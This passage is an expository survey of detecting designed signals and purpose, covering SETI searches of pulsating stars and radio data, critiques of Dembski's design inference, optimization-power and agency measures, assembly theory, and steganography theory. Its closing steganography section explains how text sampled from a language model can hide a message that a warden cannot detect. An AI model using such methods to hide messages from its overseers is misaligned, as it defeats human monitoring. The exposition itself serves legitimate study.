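The program also converted the steps into bits and compared them with a catalog of sequences that a sender might expect strangers to recognize, including the primes, the Fibonacci numbers, the counting numbers and the digits of π. It found matches in 1,129 light curves, the best with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁵. About 25,000 light curves had enough bits for a match to be possible, so chance alone would produce one or two matches that good. After correction for the number of light curves, a match needed a p-value below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to be significant, and none met that threshold.

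Many of the matches had a common cause. In 91 light curves, the program reported the counting numbers from 72 to 76. In eight-bit binary, these numbers nearly repeat every three digits, similar to the timing pattern that extra pulsations create in some RR Lyrae stars, which repeats about every 2.7 cycles. Guillochon points out that a beacon would not send the same five numbers from 91 unrelated stars.

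An earlier run of the survey included a control for such accidents. Guillochon compared 12,054 stars with the real catalog, with a version that swapped every 0 and 1, and with a version that reversed every sequence. The real catalog matched 98 stars, the swapped one 91 and the reversed one 99. No sender has an obvious reason to use the altered sequences, so the similar counts are best explained by chance resemblances in all three catalogs. Counts of this size vary by about ten by chance, so the control could not exclude one or two genuine messages among the 98, and the evidence against those comes from the p-values.

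Guillochon concluded that the survey had found no beacon. No star came close to meeting all four conditions for a convincing one. The signal would need to contain a recognizable sequence that the program could also extract without the catalog, it would need clear steps between two levels, and the sequence would need to repeat in both halves of the data. The star's brightness should also not vary at the frequency of the steps, since that would suggest a second pulsation.

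#### Searching for designed inefficiency

These pattern tests all depend on redundancy, such as a repeated word, a famous sequence or a small set of step sizes. A beacon needs some redundancy for strangers to notice it, but a fully efficient message has none and looks random, like the black-body signal discussed earlier. Guillochon therefore calls this kind of work "a search for designed inefficiency". One of the stars could be carrying a compressed message that none of the tests would detect.

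Guillochon cautions that even a perfectly compressed message has to move the pulses, which adds scatter to their timing. If half the bits are ones and each advances the star by δt, the extra scatter has a standard deviation of δt/2 per pulsation. The smallest codes that the survey could find reliably in RR Lyrae stars have a δt of 118 to 197 seconds, so they would add 59 to 99 seconds of scatter. A quiet star of this type has a scatter of 20 to 40 seconds. Such a code would make the scatter two to five times larger, and the star would stand out from others of its class.

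Guillochon did not run that test. The test could not show what caused the extra scatter, but it would produce a list of stars worth studying. It could miss a weaker transmitter. One that captured a twentieth of the star's light and used a tenth of that would shift each pulse by only 0.7 seconds, far less than the star's natural variation.

### Searches that need no readable message

#### Waste heat and excess energy

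Even a sender who compresses a message must use energy. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested looking for civilisations that surround a star with structures to collect its light. Whatever they do with that energy, nearly all of it must eventually leave as heat. A complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 120 °C if it radiated only from its outer surface, and would glow most strongly in the infrared. Guillochon lists several searches for such heat that used the infrared satellites IRAS and WISE and the Gaia telescope.

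Warm dust around a star absorbs visible light and gives off infrared, just as an artificial structure would, so an infrared excess by itself shows only that something is absorbing starlight. Sheikh says that astronomers need other kinds of observation and more modelling to tell dust from an artificial structure.

Radio astronomers face a similar problem when they look for excess energy spread over a wide band. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) used a survey that measures total power between 2 and 4 GHz, whatever form the signal takes. Croft compared the stars' positions with a catalog of radio sources and found 51 reliable matches, of which only one or two should be coincidences. Fifty were stars of types already known to emit radio waves naturally, and the remaining source was not at its star's position.

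Croft then measured the radio power at the position of almost every star, including those with no catalogued source. Flares can look like a transmitter's signal, so for most power levels Croft considered only 32,985 apparently single stars that were hotter than red dwarfs and did not belong to a known class of radio emitters. One showed steady emission, but chance fluctuations alone should have produced 1.3 such cases.

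#### The timing of symbols

A spread-spectrum transmitter spreads its signal over a wide band using a code that the receiver also has. In *Interstellar Communication* (2011), David Messerschmitt argued that an interstellar signal should look like a burst of white noise, because interference near the receiver would then be very unlikely to resemble it. In a comment on *Intelligent Probes* (2012), a Centauri Dreams article about the proposal, he called it "hopeless" to search for such a signal without knowing its exact form. The sender would therefore have to generate the noise with an algorithm that strangers could guess, perhaps one based on a circle or a square.

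Morrison (2011) was more optimistic and argued that an observer need not know a wideband signal's structure to detect it. Most digital transmitters build their signals from a small set of waveforms, called symbols, which they send at regular intervals. The same few waveforms therefore recur even if the message is perfectly random.

An observer can look for repeated waveforms by multiplying the received signal by a delayed copy of itself and averaging. Suppose a transmitter sends two unrelated waveforms, A and B, in random order. If the delay is a whole number of symbol lengths, each symbol lines up with another, and the two match half the time. Matching pairs contribute 1 to the average and mismatched pairs about 0, so the average is about 0.5. Noise gives an average close to 0 at every delay. An observer can therefore work out the symbol length from peaks at regular delays, but not what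 any symbol means.

This fails if B is A turned upside down, a common choice, because matching pairs then contribute 1, mismatched pairs contribute −1, and the average is 0. Morrison's solution, symbol-wise autocorrelation, calculates the result for each pair separately and adds the absolute values, so both kinds of pair contribute 1. Harp and colleagues did not use it because it would have needed several orders of magnitude more computing.

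Astronomers used the simpler method in 243 observations with the Allen Telescope Array in California and found no extraterrestrial signals. About two fifths of the observations targeted known bright sources such as quasars and pulsars, because a strong source that astronomers regard as natural could in principle hide a rapidly varying message that ordinary instruments would average away. Gas between the stars distorts wideband signals by delaying low frequencies more than high ones, but it distorts every copy of a waveform in the same way, so the copies still match.

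The method is not very sensitive. To be detected, a transmitter must be about five times as powerful as one found by simply measuring total power, and 10,000 times as powerful as a narrowband transmitter. But a detection is much less ambiguous, because Harp and colleagues know of no natural source that repeats a radio waveform in this way.

A sender who wants to be found can make the search easier. *A new class of SETI beacons that contain information* (2012) proposes sending any wideband signal together with a delayed copy of itself. The autocorrelation of the received signal then has a peak at that delay, whatever the signal contains. The copy adds no information, so the sender spends power on it only to attract attention. Autocorrelation can't detect a sender who never reuses a waveform, as in Shannon's scheme with a shared list of noise samples.

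### What a null result rules out

A search that finds nothing rules out only the transmitters it would have detected. The minimum detectable power depends heavily on distance. The FAST observations of 3I/ATLAS exclude narrowband transmitters on the object above about 3 milliwatts, within the frequencies and hours covered. Croft quotes a limit of around 10¹³ watts from a search of 1,327 nearby stars. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a search of about 400,000 star systems at greater distances, which could exclude only transmitters above 10¹⁷ watts. All these figures assume the transmitter radiates equally in every direction, so one that aimed a beam at Earth could be detected at much lower power.

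Some searches can rule out only signals sent in a particular way. In *A Green Bank Telescope search for narrowband technosignatures* (2022), astronomers observed 12 planetary systems as a planet passed in front of its star, a moment that both sender and observer could predict. They could exclude only signals that were timed to that event and more than 60 times as powerful as the former Arecibo radar. Even this depended on two unexplained signals not reappearing.

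Astronomers can add artificial signals to real data to find out what a search would have detected. Guillochon did this with timing codes. In the best data, from RR Lyrae stars observed by the TESS space telescope, the program flagged half of the codes when each 1 in the code advanced the star's pulsation by at least 0.24% to 0.4% of its period. Sending such a code would take at least 39% to 66% of the star's light. For Cepheids and β Cephei stars, the program did not flag half the codes at any realistic strength. In the ground-based surveys, which supplied 82% of the light curves, the program sometimes detected very slow codes but could not decode any. Guillochon's search therefore mainly provides evidence about very powerful beacons in RR Lyrae stars.

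A large survey can also limit how common transmitters are. Croft had one steady detection among 32,666 usable stars. If the expected number of detections were 4.74, a survey would find one or none only 5% of the time. Dividing 4.74 by 32,666 gives about 1.45 in 10,000, in line with Croft's conclusion that fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of these stars have a steady transmitter above 10⁹ watts per hertz. Croft cites an estimate of 400 watts per hertz for all the radio power that now leaks from the Earth, so the survey would have missed a planet with the same leakage around any of these stars.

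## From finding structure to inferring purpose

Many processes without a purpose produce order. In 1967 the astronomer Jocelyn Bell found a radio source that pulsed every 1.337 seconds. Her team named it LGM-1, for "little green men". Elsberry and Shallit (2009), in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*, recount why the team rejected an intelligent sender. Measurements of the source's position ruled out a transmitter on Earth. Then similar signals turned up in other parts of the sky, and it seemed implausible that several civilisations were sending them. The sources were spinning neutron stars, called pulsars.

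Order and usefulness can both arise without a designer, so an observer needs other evidence to infer one. Ice crystals grow with sixfold symmetry, some fungi spread in circles up to 200 metres across, and repeated freezing and thawing sorts stones into polygons. The parts of living things are a harder case because they are also useful, but natural selection produced the eye without anyone planning it.

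### Dembski's design inference

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski proposed a general method in his book *The Design Inference* (1998). He is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of an intelligent cause. Biologists reject that claim, but the method can be judged separately from it, and most of the book's examples have nothing to do with biology.

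Dembski treats specified complexity as the sign of design. "Complexity" means improbability, and an event is "specified" if it matches a pattern that the observer has independently of the event. In *Another Way to Detect Design?*, published by Metanexus, Dembski compares the event to an arrow that hits a small target. Chance is a poor explanation for the hit if the target was already on the wall, but not if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards.

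Statisticians normally require the target pattern to be fixed before the data are collected. Dembski considers this too strict, because codebreakers find a key only after intercepting a message, and once the key works, nobody doubts that the message was designed. In his account, a pattern found afterwards is acceptable if it comes from background knowledge that does not depend on the event.

Fitelson, Stephens and Sober (1999), in *How Not to Detect Design*, summarize the method as a filter:

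1. If the event is highly probable, attribute it to a regularity, such as a law of nature.
2. Otherwise attribute it to chance, unless it is both very improbable and specified.
3. If it is both, infer design.

Dembski's main example is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey official who decided which party's candidates would appear first on the ballot. Caputo, a Democrat, put the Democrats first in 40 of 41 elections and said he had drawn lots. There are 2⁴¹ possible sequences of 41 draws, and 42 of them have at least 40 Democrats, so fair draws would favor the Democrats this heavily about once in 52 billion attempts. For events anywhere in the history of the universe, Dembski sets the limit at about 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, or roughly 500 bits of improbability. He gets this figure by multiplying generous estimates of the number of particles, the age of the universe in seconds, and the number of changes each particle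 can undergo per second.

### What a design hypothesis must predict

Fitelson and colleagues agree that the evidence against Caputo is strong, but for a different reason. A clerk who favoured his own party would very probably list it first nearly every time, whereas a clerk who drew lots fairly would not. This comparison needs both the probability of the evidence given design and its probability given chance, but Dembski's filter uses only the probability given chance.

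They use an urn example to show that a low probability counts against a hypothesis only if a rival hypothesis makes the result more probable. The urn contains either 10% or 1% green balls, and someone draws ten balls, of which seven are green. This would happen about once in 114,000 attempts under the 10% hypothesis, but it is about 7.5 million times less probable under the 1% hypothesis. Since one of the two must be true, the result favors the 10% hypothesis even though it is improbable under both.

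The filter also requires the observer to eliminate every chance explanation, including those that nobody has thought of. Elsberry and Shallit point out that Dembski tested only one for Caputo, a fair coin. They suggest others, not all of them serious, such as a mobster who forced Caputo's choice on all but one occasion, or a trick coin that he used by mistake. In their view, the method will tend to attribute any event with a complicated or obscure history to design.

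They argue that the filter would have given the wrong answer about pulsars. Cosgrove (2024), in *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, thinks this is unfair, because the filter allows for natural regularities and an observer can sometimes easily rule them out. That defence works for a card game, whose possible mechanisms are well known, but it does not help an observer in 1967, when no one had yet explained the pulses.

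Dembski replied that people often reject a hypothesis, such as the idea that the moon is made of cheese, without having a better one. He also argued that a comparison of probabilities depends on his own method, because judging Caputo requires considering all sequences with at least 40 Democrats, and only a rejection region defines that group.

The calculation does not need the group. Suppose a cheating clerk would put his own party first 95% of the time. The exact sequence Caputo produced then has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ × 0.05, or about 0.0064, compared with 2⁻⁴¹ for a fair draw. Cheating makes it about 14 billion times more probable. But Dembski is right that someone has to notice that party matters before proposing a clerk who favours Democrats. In the second part of his reply, he describes an observer who sees no pattern in an event, then remembers something that reveals one and finds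 the event much more probable under design.

Someone who intercepts an encrypted file without the key usually cannot distinguish it from noise, because the digits would look the same under either hypothesis. Requiring the hypothesis of design to make predictions prevents false alarms, but it does not help to find a well-hidden message.

### Whether specified complexity is well defined

Elsberry and Shallit found that Dembski used the term "complex specified information" inconsistently. He sometimes treats it as a number of bits and sometimes as a property that a thing either has or lacks. He sometimes requires a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, yet he also attributes it to the 16 digits on a credit card.

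Their more serious complaint is that an event has no probability until someone assumes a process that could have produced it. Dembski analyses a signal based on the film *Contact*, in which runs of ones represent the primes from 2 to 89, with extra ones to bring the length to 1,000 digits. Three of the assumptions that Elsberry and Shallit consider give very different results:

| Assumed source | Probability of the signal | Bits |
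|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | 1,000 |
| A source that emits a one 97.7% of the time | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 158 |
| A source that sends 24 randomly chosen primes below 100 | 2.8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 111 |

Only the first exceeds Dembski's limit of about 500 bits, and the signal alone does not show which assumption is right.

Dembski also claimed that neither chance nor fixed rules, nor any combination of them, can create specified complexity. Elsberry and Shallit give a counterexample. A program tosses a coin and adds the result, 0 or 1, to both ends of a string. After 500 tosses, the string has 1,000 digits and reads the same in both directions. Only one in 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of that length does so, which gives 500 bits of specified complexity, and more tosses would give more. Dembski could answer that the result is not improbable, because the program was certain to produce such a string. But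 that answer requires knowledge of the program, which an observer with only the output lacks.

The amount of specified complexity also depends on what the observer knows. Elsberry and Shallit imagine someone applying an unknown decryption function to a scrambled string and getting an English message of 1,000 characters. An observer would recognize the message as specified, but not the scrambled string. On Dembski's account, the function cannot have added any specified complexity, yet this observer finds it only after decryption.

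#### The later versions

Dembski changed the definition in response to the problem of probabilities. A 2005 paper required the probability to account for natural selection and every other natural mechanism, as the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb explains in *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024). This makes the inference valid but circular. An observer has to show that nature was very unlikely to produce something before calling it specified complexity, and so cannot use specified complexity as evidence that it was unlikely. Dembski's co-author Winston Ewert agreed in 2014, calling any attempt to use the measure to prove evolution improbable "deeply fallacious".

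The second edition of *The Design Inference* (2023), by Dembski and Ewert, uses a single formula:

SC(x) = −log₂ P(x) − D(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of x under the chance hypothesis, and D(x) is the length in bits of x's shortest description. *On The Improbability of Algorithmic Specified Complexity* (Ewert, Dembski and Marks, 2013) showed that chance rarely produces high values of an earlier version of this measure. The compression bound for randomness tests implies a similar result.

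The formula is a sound test of one null model, and it partly answers the complaint that the measure was undefined. The observer still has to choose P and a language for the descriptions. In *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, Dembski gives the example of ten people in a room who were all born on 1 January, an event with about 85 bits of improbability. He describes it as "everyone here was born New Year's Day". Elsewhere, Dembski and Ewert count 20 bits per word. At that rate, the seven words take 140 bits and the score is −55. The four words "all born January first" take 80 bits, which raises the score to 5. Dembski says that in informal use people judge whether a description is short and natural.

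Cosgrove objects to the use of names as descriptions. Dembski and Ewert give Lincoln's Gettysburg Address 7,286 bits of improbability and subtract 40 for its two-word title. But nobody could reconstruct the speech from the title without already having the text. By the same method, someone could name a string of noise "Random Sequence #1" and give it a high score. Cosgrove also corrects their figure for the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script. They subtracted the length of a description that covers only the five most common words, which make up 5% of the text. When the description covers the whole text, the score falls from 21,509 bits to 847.

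Cosgrove concludes that information measures can detect order but cannot tell organization from randomness, because a speech or a genome needs a long description, just as noise does. This holds for a fully compressed speech, which has no redundancy left. It is too strong for ordinary English, whose redundancy makes it easy to tell from random letters, though Cosgrove would count that redundancy as order.

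*A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026) adds that the formula does not account for whether a structure is useful. A whale that grew into the exact shape of a sequoia tree would score very highly but would not survive. A measure of purpose therefore has to include some standard of success.

### Optimization power

Biologists had already defined such a measure, called functional information. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible sequences that do a job at least as well as the one observed. Suppose a stretch of DNA has 1,000 letters, and 4⁶⁰⁰ of the 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences do its job at least as well. The fraction is 4⁻⁴⁰⁰, so the stretch has 800 bits of functional information.

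Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, applies the same calculation to any process that pursues a goal. The goal takes the form of a preference ordering, a ranking of all possible outcomes from worst to best. Then

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as preferred as the actual one / all outcomes)

A panel of 20 on-off switches has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. Suppose an observer finds the switches in the only setting that opens a safe. If the goal was to open it, one outcome in 1,048,576 is at least as good as the actual one, and

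−log₂ (1 / 1,048,576) = 20 bits

The score depends on the goal. If 1,023 other settings also open the safe, the fraction is 1,024 in 1,048,576 and the score falls to 10 bits. If the goal was to keep the safe shut and only this setting opens it, the actual setting is the worst possible one, so every setting is at least as good and the score is zero. For any setting, some goal ranks it first and gives it 20 bits. An observer who can see every switch but does not know the goal therefore cannot calculate the score.

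An unknown goal acts like a missing key. An observer who knows the goal can quickly check that the setting is special, but to one who doesn't, it looks like any other setting. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself with 30 coin flips that look random, asking how anyone could know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence.

His answer is similar to the compression test. It is worth assuming that a mind exists if stating what it wants and how capable it is makes the total description of events shorter. Naming one setting out of 1,048,576 as the goal takes 20 bits, which is as many as the goal explains, so the description gets no shorter. If someone scrambles the switches five times and they return to the same setting each time, the goal explains 100 bits and still takes only 20 to name.

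However, a simpler explanation may work just as well. In Yudkowsky's example of a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" describes the coin as well as "it wants to land heads". Assuming a goal becomes useful when the observer can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there, particularly after something has disturbed it.

A high score does not imply a mind. The DNA sequence with 800 bits of functional information could have arisen by natural selection, if useful letters became established one at a time at 400 positions. The score measures only how unlikely a random choice was to do so well. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post points out that even a positive score can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits suggests that there was none.

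Counting all outcomes equally is also a choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead allows for a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. The observer therefore needs a null model as well as a goal. For example, if a spring already pushes most of the switches into the right position, the setting that opens the safe is much less impressive.

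### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to test whether a goal explains a system's behavior better than a mechanism does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people explain some systems by physical causes and others by beliefs and desires. Physics predicts a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground" does, because the supposed desire does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. For a neural network that plays Go, the goal is the more useful explanation, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, while the full mechanism is a huge list of numbers.

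Their test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It has two kinds of explanation:

- A device reacts to the type of cell in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ fixed rules of this kind. The calculation also allows for devices that sometimes depart from their rule.
- An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. At each step it takes one of the best moves towards that balloon, except for a certain proportion of mistakes.

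For each kind, they average the probability of the observed moves over all the versions it includes. Giving the two kinds equal chances at the start, Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

In one example the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The negative natural logarithm of the probability of its moves is 11.31 for agents and 18.16 for devices, and a lower number means a better fit. The difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the figures are 37.48 for agents and 18.01 for devices, so a device is far more probable. Following walls also looks like the work of a device, because the rule "turn right at a wall" is enough to explain it without supposing that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

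An agent does not have to be efficient. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that could have taken 36. The agent explanation was still clearly the better one, because the balloon was so hard to reach by simple reactions.

The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. The figure was 64.49 for devices and 92.14 for agents that keep one goal throughout, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agents' figure fell to 30.30 and the triangle looked like an agent instead. A triangle heading for an unmarked cell would cause the same difficulty, since none of the four goals involves that cell.

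In another test, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps. The method gave a 92% probability of a device and 8% of an agent, which is misleading because it assumes one of the two must be right. The negative log probability of the moves was 141.64 for devices and 144.11 for agents, but it is only 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, under a null model in which each of the four moves is equally likely. The moves are therefore about 20 times more probable under the null model than under the device explanation, so an observer should include the null model as a third option.

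In 2024 Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues proposed a related measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a suspected goal, they consider decision-makers that achieve it to different degrees and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting decision-maker predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. A system that always picks the better of two options scores 1 bit per choice. One that does so 90% of the time scores about 0.53 bits, and one that chooses at random scores zero.

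They also give a method for an unknown goal, which searches a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's choices. The set has to be limited, because otherwise the search can always find a goal that consists of making exactly the choices the system made.

### Signs of a long history

#### Logical depth

Another approach is to look for signs that an object took a long time to make. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett defined a measure called logical depth. In one common version, a string's logical depth is the shortest running time of any program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does. The allowance s prevents a single program that is slightly shorter but much slower than the others from determining the result.

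A million zeros are shallow, because a tiny program prints them quickly. Noise is shallow too, because its shortest program just copies out digits it already contains. A deep string, such as the outcome of a long simulation with simple rules, has a short description that takes a long time to unpack. Bennett also proved that a fast, simple process is unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one.

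Logical depth is evidence of a long computation but not of purpose, since evolution and other natural processes can compute too. Nobody can calculate depth in general, because that would require finding the shortest program that produces a given output.

#### Assembly theory

Assembly theory uses a measure that is easier to apply, called the assembly index. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, where anything already built can be reused. The word BANANA takes four steps, compared with five without reuse. The four steps are joining N and A, joining two copies of NA, joining B and A, and joining BA to NANA.

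The theory combines this index with the number of copies. A complicated molecule might form once by accident, but undirected chemistry is unlikely to make many identical copies of it. In the version published in 2023, a sample containing Nₜ objects has the assembly

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1) / Nₜ

where aᵢ is the index of each type of object and nᵢ is its number of copies. A type with only one copy adds nothing.

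In 2021 Stuart Marshall, Lee Cronin and colleagues tested the idea on molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments, and for about a hundred known molecules the number of distinct fragments rose with the assembly index. They used this relationship to estimate the index of unknown molecules in samples from living things, minerals, a meteorite and laboratory chemistry. Only samples from living things or materials made by them gave an index above about 15.

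Hector Zenil and colleagues argued that the assembly index is a form of data compression. They applied ordinary compression methods, such as Huffman coding, to the same kind of data and found that these methods separated living from non-living samples about as well as the index did, or better. Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated in 2024 that some molecular clusters found in minerals have indices as high as those of large biological molecules, which weakens the case for a universal threshold.

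Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues replied that the assembly index is mathematically different from Huffman coding and other standard measures, and gave strings for which the measures give different results. They added that the index is only half of the theory, which uses copy numbers to measure selection instead of looking for the shortest description. The reply shows that the measures are not identical, but not that the assembly index sorts real samples better, which was the practical part of the criticism.

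Even a perfect threshold would indicate life or its products, not necessarily intention. In *Substrate-Agnostic 3x*, Likavčan (2026) describes the index as a way to quantify features of evolved objects in general. Likavčan also notes that nobody has yet turned it into a method for observing distant planets, and that any chemical sign of life is ambiguous until astronomers rule out non-living sources.

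### The proposals applied to a pseudorandom string

In the earlier example, AES produces a million bits from a 128-bit seed. We'll assume the generator itself takes 5,000 bits to describe. An observer who doesn't already have the seed has no realistic chance of finding it.

| Proposal | Without the seed | With the seed |
|---|---|---|
| Specified complexity, against fair coin flips | About 0 bits | About 995,000 bits |
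| Optimization power | No value, as the goal is unknown | 999,872 bits, if the goal was to produce any output of this generator |
| Agent or device | Neither beats random choice | A device |
| Logical depth | Appears shallow | Shallow |
| Assembly | High index, but only one copy | The same |

Specified complexity changes most when the observer learns the seed. Without the seed, the shortest description the observer can find is the string itself, so subtracting its length leaves a score of zero. With the seed, the description shrinks to 5,128 bits and the score rises. The score therefore measures what the observer knows, as Elsberry and Shallit argued.

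Even someone who has the seed must specify a goal to measure optimization power. If the goal was to produce any output of the generator, only 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings would have met it, so the score is high. If the goal was only to pass the usual randomness tests, a large share of all strings would have met it, so the score is close to zero.

Logical depth fails for a different reason. AES is fast by design, so a computer can generate the string from its short description in a fraction of a second. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would find the string shallow.

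The assembly index alone would be badly misleading, because random strings score high. A million zeros take at most 25 joins, while a million random digits take tens of thousands because they contain few long repeats. A pseudorandom string looks just as complicated. The rule about copies prevents a false alarm, since a string that appears only once adds nothing to the total. If the same million digits appeared twice, the observer would have excellent evidence of copying, even without the seed. A careful sender avoids this by never reusing a seed.

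The seed also reveals little about purpose. Someone might have generated these digits to run a weather simulation, to draw lottery numbers, or to encrypt a letter by combining the digits with its text. The encrypted letter would also look like noise, but an observer with the seed could remove the digits and read it. In the other two cases there is no message to find. The observer would have to see how someone used the digits to learn what they were for.

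## Hiding information inside output that looks natural

An encrypted letter looks like noise, which makes it conspicuous among ordinary letters. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, so that an observer doesn't suspect it is there. The sender tries to make the output match a cover distribution, such as the distribution of ordinary letters.

### The prisoners' problem

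In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described a situation that researchers still use as the standard example. Alice and Bob are in separate prison cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will put them both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. Encryption would stop him from learning the plan, but he would know they had something to hide.

In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) recount that postal censors in the Second World War crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random. A censor who alters letters like this is called an active warden, and he can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. If he could replace every letter with a new, innocent one, nothing hidden would get through, so the paper's proof that hidden messages survive assumes that his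 changes are limited. A passive warden only reads the letters and must decide from them whether they hide anything.

### Two definitions of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the passive warden's task as a hypothesis test between the distribution of innocent covers and the distribution of covers containing a message. A system is ε-secure if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is less than ε, and perfectly secure if they are identical. By the earlier bound, a small ε keeps the warden's error rates high, however much computing power he has.

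Hopper and colleagues defined security against wardens with limited computing power. The warden may first collect as many innocent samples as he likes. He then gets access to either the hiding system or the ordinary channel, and he may choose the messages for the system to hide. The system is secure if every efficient warden has only a negligible advantage in telling the two apart. This is like the definition of a pseudorandom generator, with the cover distribution in place of coin flips.

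They proved that secure steganography in this sense exists if and only if one-way functions do. One-way functions are enough to build a hiding system. Conversely, a system that conceals the existence of a message also conceals its content, so it is a kind of encryption that requires one-way functions. Steganography and ordinary ciphers therefore depend on the same unproved assumption that one-way functions exist.

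The theorem also has two conditions on the cover. The channel must be unpredictable enough that every possible next block has a probability below one half, because a channel whose next output is certain cannot carry a message. The sender must also be able to draw fresh samples from the cover distribution, given everything sent so far. Hopper and colleagues call the second condition the "weakest point" of their constructions. A person who writes two replies to the same letter remembers the first while writing the second, so the replies are not independent, and a real warden could exploit that dependence. The timing of the messages must also look natural.

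### Why perfect hiding is possible

Sampling from a distribution requires random choices. If a well-encrypted message supplies those choices instead of coin tosses, the results follow the same distribution, because the encrypted message is indistinguishable from coin tosses. The decoder for the four-letter source worked the same way.

The warden may even know the method. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) explains that hiding information undetectably requires no separate secret key if the information already looks like random noise. A warden who tried to extract a message from a letter would get noise whether or not the letter contained one.

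Under Cachin's definition, *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) gives the maximum rate of perfect hiding as the entropy of the cover source, which is 1.75 bits per letter for the four-letter source. English has about 1 bit per letter, so a 2,000-letter page could hide at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of plain text at eight bits each. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), the most efficient perfectly secure schemes pair messages with covers in a way that preserves both distributions and makes the pair as predictable as possible.

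All this requires the sender to know the cover distribution exactly. According to the review *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), nobody knows it exactly for digital media such as photographs, so every practical scheme for such media is imperfect. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich observe that real systems often fail because their designers overestimated how well senders can sample covers. They also show that knowing too little about what came earlier in a conversation can be catastrophic for the sender.

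If people routinely send each other text from a language model, a sender can in principle match that cover exactly. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, so anyone who runs it can know the distribution of its text. A warden would find no sign of a hidden message, even with his own copy of the model.

However, the output matches only that model's text. A warden who expects letters written by people can use any difference between their style and the model's as evidence that a machine wrote the letter. This is evidence of a hidden message only if innocent correspondents never use such models.

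### The square-root law

If a sender's imitation is slightly wrong, every output contains a little evidence, and the evidence adds up. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, works through a simple case. The cover is a series of n independent binary digits, each of which is a one with probability p. Hiding m bits affects m of the digits, at positions the warden doesn't know, and those digits are ones with probability q instead. From the warden's point of view, the probability of a one at any position has changed by

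δ = (m/n)(q − p)

For a small change δ, the divergence per digit is about δ² / 2p(1 − p). It depends on the square of δ because divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the distributions match, and so rises very slowly at first. Divergence adds up over independent digits, which gives a total of

D ≈ n × (m/n)² × (q − p)² / 2p(1 − p) = (m²/n) × a constant

The risk therefore stays constant as long as m²/n does, so the safe payload m grows only as √n. Ker proves that some detector becomes arbitrarily accurate if m grows faster than √n, and that every detector approaches random guessing if m grows more slowly.

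Suppose 60% of the cover's digits are ones, compared with 50% of the digits that carry the message. If Alice hides 20 bits in 1,000 digits, the expected number of ones falls from 600 to 598. The count varies by about 15 by chance, so the warden learns almost nothing from it. At the same 2% rate, she hides 2,000 bits in 100,000 digits. The expected count then falls by 200, while chance variation grows only to about 155. The table gives the best possible advantage in each case.

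| Digits in the cover | Hidden bits | Warden's best advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.48 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 | 200,000 | Almost 1 |

Under the square root law, a sender who can safely hide 20 bits in 1,000 samples can hide about 200 in 100,000, not 2,000. After hiding 20 bits in her first 1,000 digits, Alice can hide only about 8 more in the next 1,000 without increasing her overall risk. A sender who keeps hiding bits at any fixed rate will eventually be caught.

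Real covers are not made of independent digits, but Tomáš Filler, Ker and Jessica Fridrich proved that the law also holds for Markov chains, in which each digit's probabilities depend on the digit before it. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) describes the law as both a collection of theorems and an empirical observation.

#### The length of the key

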